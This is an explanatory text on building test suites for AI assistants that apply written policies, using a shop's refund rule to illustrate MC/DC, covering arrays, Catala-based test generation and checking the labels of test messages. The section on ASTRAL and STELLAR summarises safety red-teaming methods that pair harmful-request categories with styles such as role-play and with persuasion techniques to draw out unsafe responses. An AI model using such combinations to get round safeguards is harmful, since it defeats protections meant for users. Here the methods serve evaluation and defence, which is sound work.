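The two cases differ in one condition and have different outcomes. A suite with such a pair for every condition also meets the second and third requirements.

Without the fourth requirement, coverage can be almost worthless. In the example below, each case is four digits giving the values of D, W, U and F in that order, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The cases 1101 (refund) and 0010 (no refund) give every condition both values and produce both outcomes, but a model that refunded every final-sale item and nothing else would pass both.

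In general, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 cases for n conditions, while testing all combinations needs 2ⁿ. Lee's algorithm always reaches the n + 1 minimum for formulas in which each condition appears only once. The refund formula fits this description, as did all but 70 of the 20,256 decisions in a study of aircraft software that Lee cites, although most of the decisions that fit had only one condition. Prose policies may repeat conditions more often. For example, a shop's policy of refunding "unused items returned within 30 days and defective items returned within 30 days" translates to (U ∧ W) ∨ (D ∧ W), which the tester can rewrite as W ∧ (U ∨ D) so that each condition appears once.

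Some conditions can't change alone. A policy may mention both "opened" and "used", for example, but a customer can't use an item without opening it. A looser version of the criterion, masking MC/DC, lets other conditions differ between the two cases, as long as changing only the condition being tested would still change the outcome in each case.

Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure of testing, not a method. In aviation, engineers derive tests from the requirements and then use MC/DC to measure how much of the code's logic those tests exercised. A language model has no readable formula to measure, so a policy tester applies MC/DC to the policy's formula instead. This has a precedent in NASA's software handbook, which recommends MC/DC for written requirements with several conditions when testing every combination is impractical. The handbook first advises rewriting such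 a requirement, if possible, so that it no longer combines conditions.

### Five cases for the refund policy

The refund formula D ∨ (W ∧ U ∧ ¬F) has four conditions, so five cases are enough. Using the same jacket in every case makes it easier to attribute a change in outcome to the condition that changed.

| Case (DWUF) | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 | Unworn jacket, day 30 | refund |
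| 0010 | Unworn jacket, day 31 | no refund |
| 0100 | Worn jacket, day 30 | no refund |
| 0111 | Unworn final-sale jacket, day 30 | no refund |
| 1010 | Unworn jacket with a broken zip, day 31 | refund |

Four pairs show the effects of the four conditions:

- W, the time limit: 0110 and 0010.
- U, unused: 0110 and 0100.
- F, final sale: 0110 and 0111.
- D, defective: 0010 and 1010.

Because the first two cases fall on days 30 and 31, they also test the boundary at no extra cost.

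Each refusal must have exactly one cause. If the customer in case 0010 mentioned a loose seam, the jacket might count as defective and the right answer would change. The system in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* guards against this with two automatic repairs. It fills in facts that a language model left out of a test that should succeed, and it checks that a test meant to fail does not satisfy the rule by accident.

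The suite fully meets the criterion but contains no defective final-sale item, so a model that treats the final-sale ban as absolute gives the right answer in all five cases. The four requests in the opening table have the same gap. Adding a worn jacket (case 0100) would bring them to full MC/DC, but the broken toaster would still be missing.

This follows from the formula. The time limit, the unused condition and the final-sale ban matter only when the item is intact and the other two conditions favour a refund, so their three pairs are fixed and together use four cases. The fifth case must show the effect of a defect by differing from one of the three refusals only in D, which leaves 1010, 1100 and 1111. Any of these completes the suite under MC/DC, but only 1111 involves a final-sale item.

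Replacing 1010 with 1111, an unworn final-sale jacket with a broken zip on day 30, therefore keeps full coverage and catches the absolute ban. But the suite then has no late return of a defective item, so a model that refunds defective items only within 30 days would pass, though case 1010 would have caught it.

Adding a sixth case removes the need to choose. In *Syntactic Logic Coverage*, a university lecture, Johnson-Matthews sorts mistakes in a logical formula into nine classes, such as omitting a condition, negating one or inserting one that does not belong. The absolute ban is an insertion, because it turns "defective" into "defective and not final sale". A stronger criterion, multiple unique true point coverage, targets insertions. For each part of the formula that is sufficient for a refund, it requires cases in which only that part is true. Across those cases, every condition outside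 that part must be true at least once and false at least once.

For "defective", cases 1111 and 1000 do this. Case 1000 is a worn, regular-price jacket with a broken zip, returned late. The time limit, the unused condition and final sale each take both values across the two cases, so a model that adds any extra requirement for defective items fails at least one of them. The criterion cannot be fully met for the other part of the formula, because a defective item always qualifies through "defective" as well. This is harmless here because adding "not defective" to that part would not change any outcome. Together with the other four cases, 1111 and 1000 make a suite of six that exposes any single mistake from the nine classes that changes the policy's outcomes.

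### Three cases for each exception

The search for the missing case leads to a practical rule that requires no algebra. For each exception, test the base rule alone, the exception in force, and the exception itself overridden. For the final-sale ban, these are:

- 0110, an intact item at the regular price: refund.
- 0111, the same item on final sale: no refund.
- 1111, the same final-sale item with a defect: refund.

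Each step changes one condition and reverses the outcome. If nothing overrides an exception, as with the rule on defective items, the first two cases are enough. Each further level of exception needs one more case.

Models have made errors on cases like these. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. It was then run ten more times on each of the seven cases it had failed and got all 70 wrong, so these errors were not random. Frontier models made no mistakes on 43 other scenarios that offered several routes to eligibility without deeply nested exceptions.

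Simpson and colleagues describe two patterns of failure. In the first, the model overlooks an exception to an exception. Case 1111 tests for this. In the second, the model does not properly check the other routes to eligibility after the main one has failed. A late return with a defect, such as 1010 or 1000, tests for this.

Simpson and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately. It reduced wrongful refusals from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals. A suite with only 1111 would have shown an improvement, while including 0111 would have revealed the wrongful approvals. The researchers work for Aethis, a company with its own rule engine to promote, and most of the original failures disappeared within a month without any change in the model's name. Their results are better evidence for including and rerunning these cases than for any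 current model's error rate.

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify every rule that a conversation broke in a policy of about twenty rules on average. GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, found exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 35.3% after the researchers added exceptions that waive other rules and conditions that tighten them. A mistake about a single rule counts as a failure, and the additions also made the policies longer, so interactions between rules may explain only part of the drop.

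*ContextAdapt* (2026) tests whether models adapt to professional settings. Errors on exceptions were rare. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, the model followed the default rule although an exception applied, and in 1.3% it invoked an exception whose conditions had not been met. The benchmark has separate tests for clear exceptions, insufficient evidence and ambiguous boundaries. The shop could add a test of the second type, in which a customer calls final-sale shoes "basically faulty" but describes only a colour they dislike. The right outcome is the same as for 0111, but this case also tests whether the model applies the exception just because the customer calls the shoes faulty.

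### Exceptions as prioritised defaults

In ordinary logic, adding facts never invalidates a conclusion, but under a policy it can. An unworn jacket returned on day 10 qualifies for a refund. If we then learn that it was a final-sale item, it no longer qualifies, and if we also learn that its zip is broken, it qualifies again. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible.

Lawsky (2018), in *A Logic for Statutes*, argues that at least some reasoning with statutes is of this kind, using US tax law as her main example. She considers default logic a better model of it than standard formal logic. A default is a rule that applies unless something of higher priority defeats it. As a ranked list of defaults, the refund policy reads:

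1. If the item is defective, refund it.
2. Otherwise, if it is a final-sale item, do not refund it.
3. Otherwise, if it is unused and within 30 days, refund it.
4. Otherwise, do not refund it.

This list gives the same sixteen outcomes as the formula but keeps the rules separate. If the shop adds an exception, the tester can insert a line without rebuilding a formula. The tester can also apply the three-case rule directly to neighbouring lines.

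Catala, a programming language for laws, is built on this idea. A programmer writes each article's code directly beneath its text and can mark that code as an exception to a rule elsewhere in the law. The software then assembles the pieces. According to *Catala* (2021), exceptions can have exceptions to any depth, and the language's developers found real laws that needed this. If two exceptions of equal rank apply at once, the program reports a conflict, even when both would give the same result. If no rule applies, it returns an empty value.

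### Generating tests from law: CUTECat

*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a test generator for Catala programs. It runs the program on one concrete input and records the conditions that determined its path. It then reverses the last of these conditions, asks an SMT solver for an input that satisfies the new set, and runs the program again. It repeats this until no new path remains. Laws written in Catala suit the technique because Catala programs have no loops, which often make the number of paths unmanageable in other software.

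One small example is a 20% income tax with two exceptions. Households that earn no more than $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. CUTECat generates four cases from these rules.

| Income | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $0 tax |
| $0 | 3 | conflict between the two exceptions |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | $2,000 tax |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | $1,500 tax |

The conflict is a real ambiguity in the text, and Goutagny and colleagues leave it to lawyers to resolve. The odd income of $10,000.01 lies just above the limit, but no case has an income of exactly $10,000. A program that applied the low rate only below $10,000 would pass all four cases, so testers still need boundary values even when the cases cover every path. Their tool can also favor round amounts, which lawyers find easier to check by hand. This moves cases further from the limits, so a tester who also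 wants boundary values should add them separately.

Before the shop ranks the rules in its refund policy, the method would find the conflict over defective final-sale items and the missing rule for late returns. Once the rules are ranked as in the list above, the first path requires only that the item be defective. The solver could then choose a regular-price kettle, so the three-case rule is still needed.

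The largest trial used a Catala version of the French housing benefit for tenants, which is 19,655 lines long including the text of the law. CUTECat generated 186,390 tests in 6 hours and 37 minutes and found one conflict, which concerned people who share a rented bedroom with roommates. A developer had already noticed the conflict while writing the code and asked public administrations about it, but they thought the situation unlikely and gave no interpretation.

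To measure how well CUTECat finds errors, Goutagny and colleagues planted one fault in each of 20 copies of a restricted version of the program, by removing or duplicating exceptions or negating conditions. CUTECat found all 20, in an average of 0.55 seconds. This result applies only to faults that make the rules conflict or leave a situation uncovered, because these raise an error automatically. A tax rate wrongly entered as 15% raises no error, so somebody would have to find it by comparing the program's results with the law, which is not feasible for 186,390 cases.

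The tool also has trouble with some inputs common in policies. It can handle a number of days but only partly supports adding months, so it works better with "within 30 days" than "within a month". Some of the housing cases it generated were impossible, such as overseas homes in a zone that, as far as its developers know, contains none. Like Ostrand and Balcer's testers, its users have to add constraints to exclude such cases.

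### Policies that are too loose for logic

Laws on housing benefits may be more precise than most policies. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review Roundup Marks Reviews Lawsky's Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, describes even the US tax code as far from logically consistent, with overlapping provisions and gaps that official guidance partly resolves and partly makes worse. Lawsky's argument for default logic assumes that someone has already resolved the ambiguities and settled what the terms mean.

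The objection is right about part of almost any policy, but a tester can treat different parts differently. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (2026), which generates compliance tests from financial regulations, identifies and refines the testable formal requirements in a separate step before creating any cases. A shop can likewise apply MC/DC to its refund rules and leave "be courteous to customers" to other methods. Any coverage report should also state how many rules the formula leaves out, because readers could otherwise mistake 100% MC/DC on three refund rules for coverage of the whole policy.

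A vague word doesn't always prevent a tester from using logic to test a rule either. As with the graded values for "defective", the tester can use clear examples to test the order of the rules and keep borderline ones in a separate set. A failure in the borderline set then points to the meaning of "defective" rather than the priority of the final-sale ban.

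## Combining conditions and circumstances with covering arrays

Combinatorial interaction testing chooses cases from a list of factors, each with a few values, and does not need the formula that MC/DC uses. A factor can be a condition of the policy, such as whether the item is defective, or a circumstance of the request, such as its language.

### Covering arrays and their strength

A covering array of strength t is a table with one row per case and one column per factor. For any t factors, every possible combination of their values appears in at least one row. Testers call an array of strength 2 pairwise.

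Ten yes-or-no factors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but six cases are enough to cover every pair.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
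| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every column has three 1s, one of them in case A, and no two columns are the same. Any two factors are therefore both 1 in case A, and each is 1 in some row where the other is 0. Because their columns share the 1 in case A, their 1s fill at most five rows, which leaves at least one row where both are 0. The array can be this small because each row covers 45 of the 180 pairs of values required.

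Covering triples takes more cases than covering pairs. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives an array of 13 cases that covers every triple of ten yes-or-no factors. It states that the number of cases is proportional to vᵗ log n for n factors with v values each, where t is the strength, or the number of factors covered together. Adding factors therefore adds few cases, while adding values or raising the strength adds many. *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing* (Kuhn) reports that 45 cases cover every triple of 100 yes-or-no factors and 57 are enough for 300.

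Random cases also cover many combinations, but covering the last few takes many more cases. For ten factors with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues cover all triples with 151 cases, while random generation needs more than 900.

### How many factors a failure needs

The six cases above leave out 1,018 of the 1,024 combinations. Whether this matters depends on how many factors must coincide to cause a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data and counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. A single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%.

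They compared these results with earlier studies of other software. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. Another 233 recall reports gave too little detail to be included. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where it exposed over 80% of the bugs in two classes but only about half of those in the planner's engine and interfaces.

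Recent work still relies on these figures. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) states that failures typically involve one or two factors, and generally fewer than six.

All of this evidence comes from conventional software, where an interaction failure often lies behind nested checks in the code and occurs only when, say, the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. A language model doesn't handle a refund request through a readable series of checks, so the old records are weak evidence of how many features of a request must coincide before the model breaks a policy. *TestifAI* (2026), which presents a method for testing deep learning systems, describes it as an assumption of combinatorial testing that only a small number of factors interact. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest collecting failure data from similar systems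 and using it to choose the strength. The shop could do this with its own assistant's mistakes.

### Why pairs can miss the ordinary refund

Five cases cover every pair of values for the refund policy's four conditions. The digits again give the values of D (defective), W (within 30 days), U (unused) and F (final sale).

| Case (DWUF) | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Worn regular-price jacket, day 45 | no refund |
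| 0111 | Unworn final-sale jacket, day 10 | no refund |
| 1011 | Unworn final-sale jacket with a broken zip, day 45 | refund |
| 1101 | Worn final-sale jacket with a broken zip, day 10 | refund |
| 1110 | Unworn regular-price jacket with a broken zip, day 10 | refund |

Two of these cases have a defective final-sale item, so the suite catches a model that treats the final-sale ban as absolute, an error that an MC/DC suite can miss. But the suite doesn't contain the shop's most ordinary refund, 0110, which is an intact, unused, regular-price item returned on time. In the five cases, every defective item gets a refund and every intact item is refused, so a model that refunded only defective items would pass them all.

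The gap exists because a refund for an intact item depends on all four conditions. D and F must be false, and W and U must be true. A pairwise array guarantees that any two of these values occur together in some case, but not all four. A strength-3 array doesn't guarantee all four either. The eight cases with an odd number of 1s (0001, 0010, 0100, 0111, 1000, 1011, 1101 and 1110) cover every triple, yet the same faulty model passes them all. The eight cases with an even number of 1s also cover every triple and happen to include 0110, the required combination. Only strength 4 guarantees its inclusion, which for four conditions means running all sixteen cases.

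The failure data aren't enough to choose the right strength here, because they show how many factors typical bugs involve. The policy determines how many conditions an outcome depends on, and the tester can read this number from the formula.

### Grant and deny arrays

*Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing of Attribute Based Access Control Rules* (Kuhn, Hu and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for testing access control that derives the strength of the covering array from the rules. Pseudo-exhaustive testing means testing all combinations of the values on which a decision depends (Kuhn, Yaga and colleagues, 2018). *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing* (Kuhn, Hu and colleagues) sets out the steps of the method.

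The tester first writes the rule as a list of alternatives, each enough for a grant, and finds k, the largest number of conditions in any alternative. The refund formula already has this form. Its alternatives are "defective" and "within 30 days, unused and not final sale", so k is 3.

Each alternative then gets one grant case in which it holds and the others don't. For the second alternative, the only such case is 0110. For "defective", the tester can use cases such as 1111 or 1000. The tester can't use 1110, because the item would also qualify as an ordinary return. A model that ignored the broken zip would still approve that refund, and the test would miss the error.

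The remaining cases form the deny array, a covering array of strength k restricted to combinations that don't qualify under any alternative. For the refund policy, D must be 0 in all of these cases. The other three conditions have eight combinations, one of which qualifies for a refund. Strength 3 requires a separate case for each of the other seven.

| Array | Cases (DWUF) | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|
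| Grant | 1111, 0110 | refund |
| Deny | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0011, 0100, 0101, 0111 | no refund |

The result is 2 + 7 = 9 cases. For such a small policy, the deny array contains every possible refusal, so the reduction from sixteen cases is modest. The reduction is much greater for larger policies. For 20 rules over 50 yes-or-no attributes, with k again equal to 3, Kuhn and colleagues list 80 grant cases and 720 deny cases (an array of 36 for each rule), compared with about 10¹⁵ combinations.

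One deny case can check many combinations, because the whole case comes out as a grant if any of them wrongly triggers one. Grant cases can't combine alternatives this way, since one that works would hide one that is broken. All the cases in an array have the same required outcome, so the tester doesn't have to work out each answer separately, and any response that differs from the rest is an error.

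The two arrays protect better against wrongly granted refunds than against wrongly denied ones. If the system has an extra refund rule that isn't in the policy, has at most three conditions, and ever gives a refund it shouldn't, some case in the deny array will reveal it. The grant array has only one case per alternative, so it can miss an extra requirement for defective items, just as the five-case MC/DC suite can. As before, running both 1111 and 1000 fixes this, which makes ten cases.

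The method also assumes that there are two outcomes and that the system denies everything the policy doesn't grant. Cases where the assistant should ask for a missing fact need a separate set of tests.

### Combinations that cannot occur

Some combinations of values make no sense. Suppose the tester varies the number of messages in a conversation and the message in which the customer mentions the defect. The customer can't mention the defect in the second message if the conversation has only one.

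Deleting an impossible case from a finished array can leave a possible pair untested, because that case may have been the only one that contained the pair. The tester should instead give the constraints to the program that generates the array, so that the array covers every possible pair and contains no impossible ones.

A wrong constraint can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose a tester mistakenly believes that the shop inspects all final-sale stock, and so excludes defective final-sale items. The generator then leaves out the broken toaster, but the coverage report still shows 100% because it doesn't count excluded combinations. People who know the business should therefore review the constraints along with the rules.

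### Measuring a suite built another way

A team that wants to keep its existing tests can measure how many combinations they cover. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, distinguishes two measures. Simple t-way coverage is the share of groups of t factors for which the tests include every combination of values. Total t-way coverage is the share of all value combinations, across all such groups, that the tests include.

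The four refund conditions form six pairs of conditions and 24 pairs of values. The four requests in the opening table contain 17 of the 24, so their total pairwise coverage is 71%. Their simple coverage is zero, because every pair of conditions is missing at least one pair of values.

The five-case MC/DC suite with 1010 covers 18 of the 24 pairs, or 75%. Kuhn and colleagues prove that an MC/DC suite covers at least (t + 1)/2ᵗ of the t-way combinations of the conditions in a single formula. This is three quarters for pairs and half for triples, so the refund suite has the minimum coverage for pairs. One of its six missing pairs is "defective and final sale", so a tester can find the broken toaster case by reading the list of gaps, without having thought of it beforehand. Adding 1101 and 0001 fills all six gaps and gives a seven-case suite with full MC/DC and pairwise coverage. Available generators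 can extend an existing suite in this way automatically.

Large suites may have good coverage that nobody planned. Kuhn and colleagues examined tests for a spacecraft's software. Engineers had written over 7,000 tests for each of three systems to check normal operation, faults and performance. The suite they present in detail included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of factors. For a policy suite, the list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentage, because a single missing combination can be an exception that the shop cares about.

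### Circumstances

A circumstance, unlike a policy condition, changes how the request arrives but should not change the required outcome. A customer whose final-sale toaster is broken is owed a refund whether the message is in English or Arabic, polite or furious.

Covering arrays work better for circumstances than for conditions. The number of circumstances grows quickly, no formula relates them to one another, and the tester doesn't have to calculate new outcomes when they change. The shop might vary five of them: three languages, three tones, three message lengths, two orders of presentation and two numbers of customer messages. These make 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, but nine test cases can cover every pair of values.

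| Language | Tone | Length of each message | Order | Customer messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | neutral | short | request first | 1 |
| English | angry | medium | facts first | 3 |
| English | pleading | long | facts first | 1 |
| Spanish | neutral | medium | facts first | 1 |
| Spanish | angry | long | request first | 3 |
| Spanish | pleading | short | facts first | 3 |
| Arabic | neutral | long | facts first | 3 |
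| Arabic | angry | short | facts first | 1 |
| Arabic | pleading | medium | request first | 3 |

The tester can then combine circumstances with abstract cases in two ways. Suppose the shop has six abstract cases. Running each one in all nine rows takes 54 written cases, compared with 648 for every combination. A smaller design treats the abstract case as a sixth factor with six values, and 18 written cases are then enough to cover all pairs. This design tests the toaster case in every language and every tone, but perhaps never with an angry message in Spanish, which the 54-case design includes.

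Separating conditions from circumstances also makes failures easier to interpret. If the assistant refuses the toaster refund in all nine rows, it has probably misunderstood the rule. If it refuses only in the Arabic rows, language is the likely cause, and the tester can check by changing only the language.

### ASTRAL and STELLAR

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of design to safety tests. It combined 14 categories of harmful request with six writing styles, such as slang or role-play, and five persuasion techniques, such as citing an expert. A language model wrote three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, for a total of 1,260. As in a deny array, every prompt called for a safe response. The experiment used the full grid, but the method also allows reduced arrays, and a pairwise array would have needed 84 combinations.

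They ran the prompts on seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and compared the results with those from 1,260 prompts sampled from an existing dataset, 90 per category. On five of the models, at least two of the generator's three configurations produced more than twice as many unsafe responses as the dataset did. The best configuration's lead was 22% on Llama 3 and 31% on the older model Vicuna.

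Better coverage may explain only part of this difference. The generator had also seen 20 prompts per category that had led a model to respond unsafely, so it could imitate them. To measure the grid's contribution, a study would have to give the same generator the same examples and leave out only the required combinations.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), which includes a more direct test of coverage, describes a tool that searches for failures instead of following a fixed array. The tool starts with random combinations of content, style and distortions such as missing words. A language model turns each combination into a request, and a judge scores the system's response. The tool then keeps the combinations with the worst scores, swaps and alters some of their values, and tests the new combinations.

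Sorokin and colleagues compared the search with random choice and with an array of strength 4, giving each method the same amount of time. In safety tests on six models, the share of tests that failed was on average 2.2 times as high with the search as with the best other method. The array found about as many failures as random choice in these tests. For two assistants that recommend places to drivers, one of them an industrial system from BMW, the share of tests that failed was 2.5 times as high with the search as with the best other method. Their test design had 13 factors and 11,664,000 combinations.

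To compare the variety of failures each method found, the researchers grouped similar failures from all methods. For DeepSeek-V3, the array found failures in 88% of the groups and the search in 79%. For GPT-5-Chat, which was harder to make fail, the search was slightly ahead, with 98% against 96%. Random choice matched or slightly exceeded the array on both models, so the array had no clear advantage in variety either.

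These results are a good reason to use a search when the aim is to find as many failures as possible. A search suite is less useful for describing compliance, because it concentrates on cases similar to those that have already failed. Its failure rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary customers meet a failure, and it may omit a combination that the policy's author considers essential. The shop could start with a covering array, so that it knows which combinations it has tested, and then search around the failures it finds.

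### Failures that reduced suites leave behind

An even simpler design, called base choice, starts from one ordinary case and changes one factor at a time. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* cites a study of five conventional programs with 128 planted faults, in which base choice found as many faults as pairwise arrays while using fewer tests.

Experiments on models that answer questions about pictures give a less favourable result. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) distorted the picture in five ways, such as blurring, and the question in five ways, such as misspelling, with four levels of strength for each. This gave 20 versions of the picture, 20 of the question and 400 combinations of the two. They ran all of them for 1,500 questions on four small open models and collected 2.6 million responses. They could then work out what any smaller suite would have missed.

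Wan and Wang first selected the questions that a model answered correctly both without distortion and under each of the 40 single distortions. For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination of distortions. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed, so an average over all tests would have made the models look almost flawless. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed under at least one milder combination. Chance variation between runs explains little of this. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests on the Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing tests failed when repeated.

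They then asked how many of the vulnerable questions a tester would find with only 25 combined tests per question.

| How the tester chooses 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest distortions first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The pairwise figures are averages over 64 arrays, and even the best array did worse than starting with the strongest distortions. The arrays did beat random choice, unlike those in the *STELLAR* experiments. Wan and Wang say the arrays had limited success because a failure often requires a particular picture distortion and a particular text distortion, each at a particular level. That combination involves four factors, so a pairwise array is likely to miss it for the same reason that the five refund cases miss the ordinary refund.

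The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the distortions differ from the circumstances of a refund conversation, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants. The order of testing probably matters for current assistants too. A shop that replaces its assistant with a newer model can first test the combinations on which the old one failed, then the rest of the array.

### Choosing the factors

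The meaning of full pairwise coverage depends on how the tester divides the situation into factors. *M3-Test* treated the type and level of each distortion as separate factors, which gave four factors and allowed arrays of 25 cases. If it had treated the distorted picture and the distorted question as two factors with 20 values each, pairwise coverage would have required all 400 combinations. Both suites would have 100% pairwise coverage, so a coverage report should list the factors and their values along with the percentage.

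For a policy, the conditions come from the formula, but the tester has to find the circumstances elsewhere. Sorokin and colleagues reviewed real conversations and asked BMW's experts how drivers phrase their requests. A shop could do the same with old customer messages. Language models also readily generate factors and values for common kinds of application, and prompting them for further use cases can reveal interactions and constraints missing from the first list. Someone who knows the shop should still check the output, since a plausible factor such as "customer has a receipt" would add a condition that the policy doesn't contain.

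Each circumstance must leave the facts unchanged. A misspelling that turns "unworn" into "worn" changes condition U and may change the required outcome. Wan and Wang prevented this by never altering negations, digits or words that indicate quantity or direction. Two annotators then checked 300 altered questions and found that all of them kept their meaning.

Testers can use the results of a first round to decide what to vary in the next. In Ugarte and colleagues' tests, role-play and technical language produced the most unsafe responses overall, while the choice of persuasion technique made little difference. A tester with similar results could merge the persuasion techniques and use the freed test cases to cover more styles. But the effects varied between models, and neither style worked well on the Llama models, so it may be worth separating the persuasion techniques again for a new model.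 A covering array of any strength systematically varies only the factors that testers have listed.

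## Writing the cases as realistic requests and checking their labels

A person or a language model has to turn each row (such as 1111) of an MC/DC suite or a covering array into a message, and the message can easily describe a slightly different situation. The required outcome, or label, may then be wrong. Even if the label is still right, the case may no longer test the intended rule.

### From 1111 to a message

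Case 1111 is a defective, unused final-sale item returned within 30 days, for which the shop owes a refund. A customer might write:

> Hi, I bought the green rain jacket in your final sale on 2 June. It's been in my wardrobe with the tags on, and when I took it out today the slider had come off the zip. Can I send it back for a refund?

The message gives three of the values. The fourth, the time limit, depends on two dates, and the message gives only one. The tester has to tell the system that today is 2 July, which is day 30. If the test used the real date, the case would change as time passed. The outcome for 1111 would stay the same, because the shop refunds defective items at any time. But an intact jacket that qualifies for a refund on day 30 would not qualify the next day, so the stored label would be wrong.

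Suppose the tester asks a language model for a shorter version and gets this:

> Hi, I bought the green rain jacket on 2 June. I haven't worn it yet, but the slider has come off the zip. Can I have a refund?

This request no longer involves a final sale, so it is case 1110. The right outcome is still a refund, so checking the label would not reveal the change. But a chatbot that treats the final-sale ban as absolute would also approve this request, so the case can no longer expose that error. A draft that called the zip "a little stiff" would probably keep the final sale but no longer describe a defect, which would make it case 0111. The right outcome would then be a refusal, and a chatbot that correctly refused would fail the test.

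A written case may need order records as well as a message. Customers often forget that an item was final sale, and an assistant with access to the shop's orders should check. If the order record marks the jacket as final sale, the shorter message is a valid version of 1111 after all. The tester therefore has to decide where the system will find each value, then check the message and the records together.

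### Common faults and how to find them

The table shows four ways in which a written case can go wrong.

| Fault | Intended case | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value is missing | 0110, refund | "I never wore this jacket. Can I return it?" | With no date in the message or the records, the right response is to ask for one |
| An extra fact triggers another rule | 0100, no refund | "I'd only worn it twice when the seam split" | The jacket is now defective, so the shop owes a refund |
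| The label is wrong | 0111, no refund | A correct message about an intact final-sale jacket, labelled "refund" | A chatbot that correctly refuses fails |
| The tone is artificial | 1111, refund | "I request a refund for an unused, defective, final-sale item" | The chatbot never has to decide whether a broken zip is a defect |

A writer can easily add the extra fact by accident, because a message sounds more natural when the customer gives a reason for the return. A program can prevent many wrong labels by computing the outcome from the formula instead of having the writer choose it. The label is then right as long as the formula is right and the message preserves the values used in the formula.

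To check the values, a second person or model reads the finished message without seeing the intended row and marks each condition as true, false or "not stated". A program compares these answers with the row and applies the formula to them. For the shorter jacket message without an order record, the reader would mark D, W and U as true and F as "not stated", showing the tester which value is missing from the message. Comparing only the outcomes would miss this, because the formula here gives "refund" whether F is true or false.

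A message can be sound even when the reader marks a condition "not stated". Few customers returning an intact jacket mention that the zip works, and a message that did would sound odd. The tester can decide that silence about defects means there are none, but can't assume that a customer who doesn't give the purchase date is on time. The reader also needs to check for conditions from the whole policy, not only the rule being tested. If the shop had a separate rule for staff purchases, a message that mentioned the customer's shift at the shop could trigger it. A person should settle any mismatches and also read a sample of the matches, since the writer and the reader may misunderstand a word in the same way.

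### Tests of permitted and denied access

Many tests can be faulty even when they consist of plain values and involve no message. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that translates access policies from English into code for a rule engine, then generates tests for the code. The system accepted 389 of 485 access statements as clear enough to translate and produced working code for 371. A language model then wrote tests in which the engine should grant a request and tests in which it should refuse one. The code passed the tests that expected a grant for 305 of the 371 policies (82.2%) and the tests that expected a refusal for 367 (98.9%).

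Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute the permitted-access failures mainly to the tests, especially those for complex policies. They don't count how many failures each cause produced, but the results from their second test generator support the explanation. When the tests came from fixed rules instead of a language model, the pass rate for permitted access was 20 percentage points lower, at 62.1%.

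Denied-access tests are easier to pass than granted-access tests because one unmet condition is enough for a refusal. The engine also refuses any request that no rule allows, so a test with a missing value will usually produce the expected refusal by accident. The 98.9% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since an engine that refused every request would score 100% on these tests.

The follow-up, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, adds two automatic repairs. One fills in values missing from permitted-access tests, and the other corrects denied-access tests that satisfy the rule by accident. A program makes both repairs from the conditions in the generated code, without a language model. Suppose patients may view only their own records, and a test should show a patient being denied access to another patient's record. If the language model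 gives the patient and the record's owner the same ID, the request is for the patient's own record and the engine correctly grants access. The program then changes one value so that a condition fails. If the code allows everything it does not explicitly deny, the program instead builds a request that triggers the denial.

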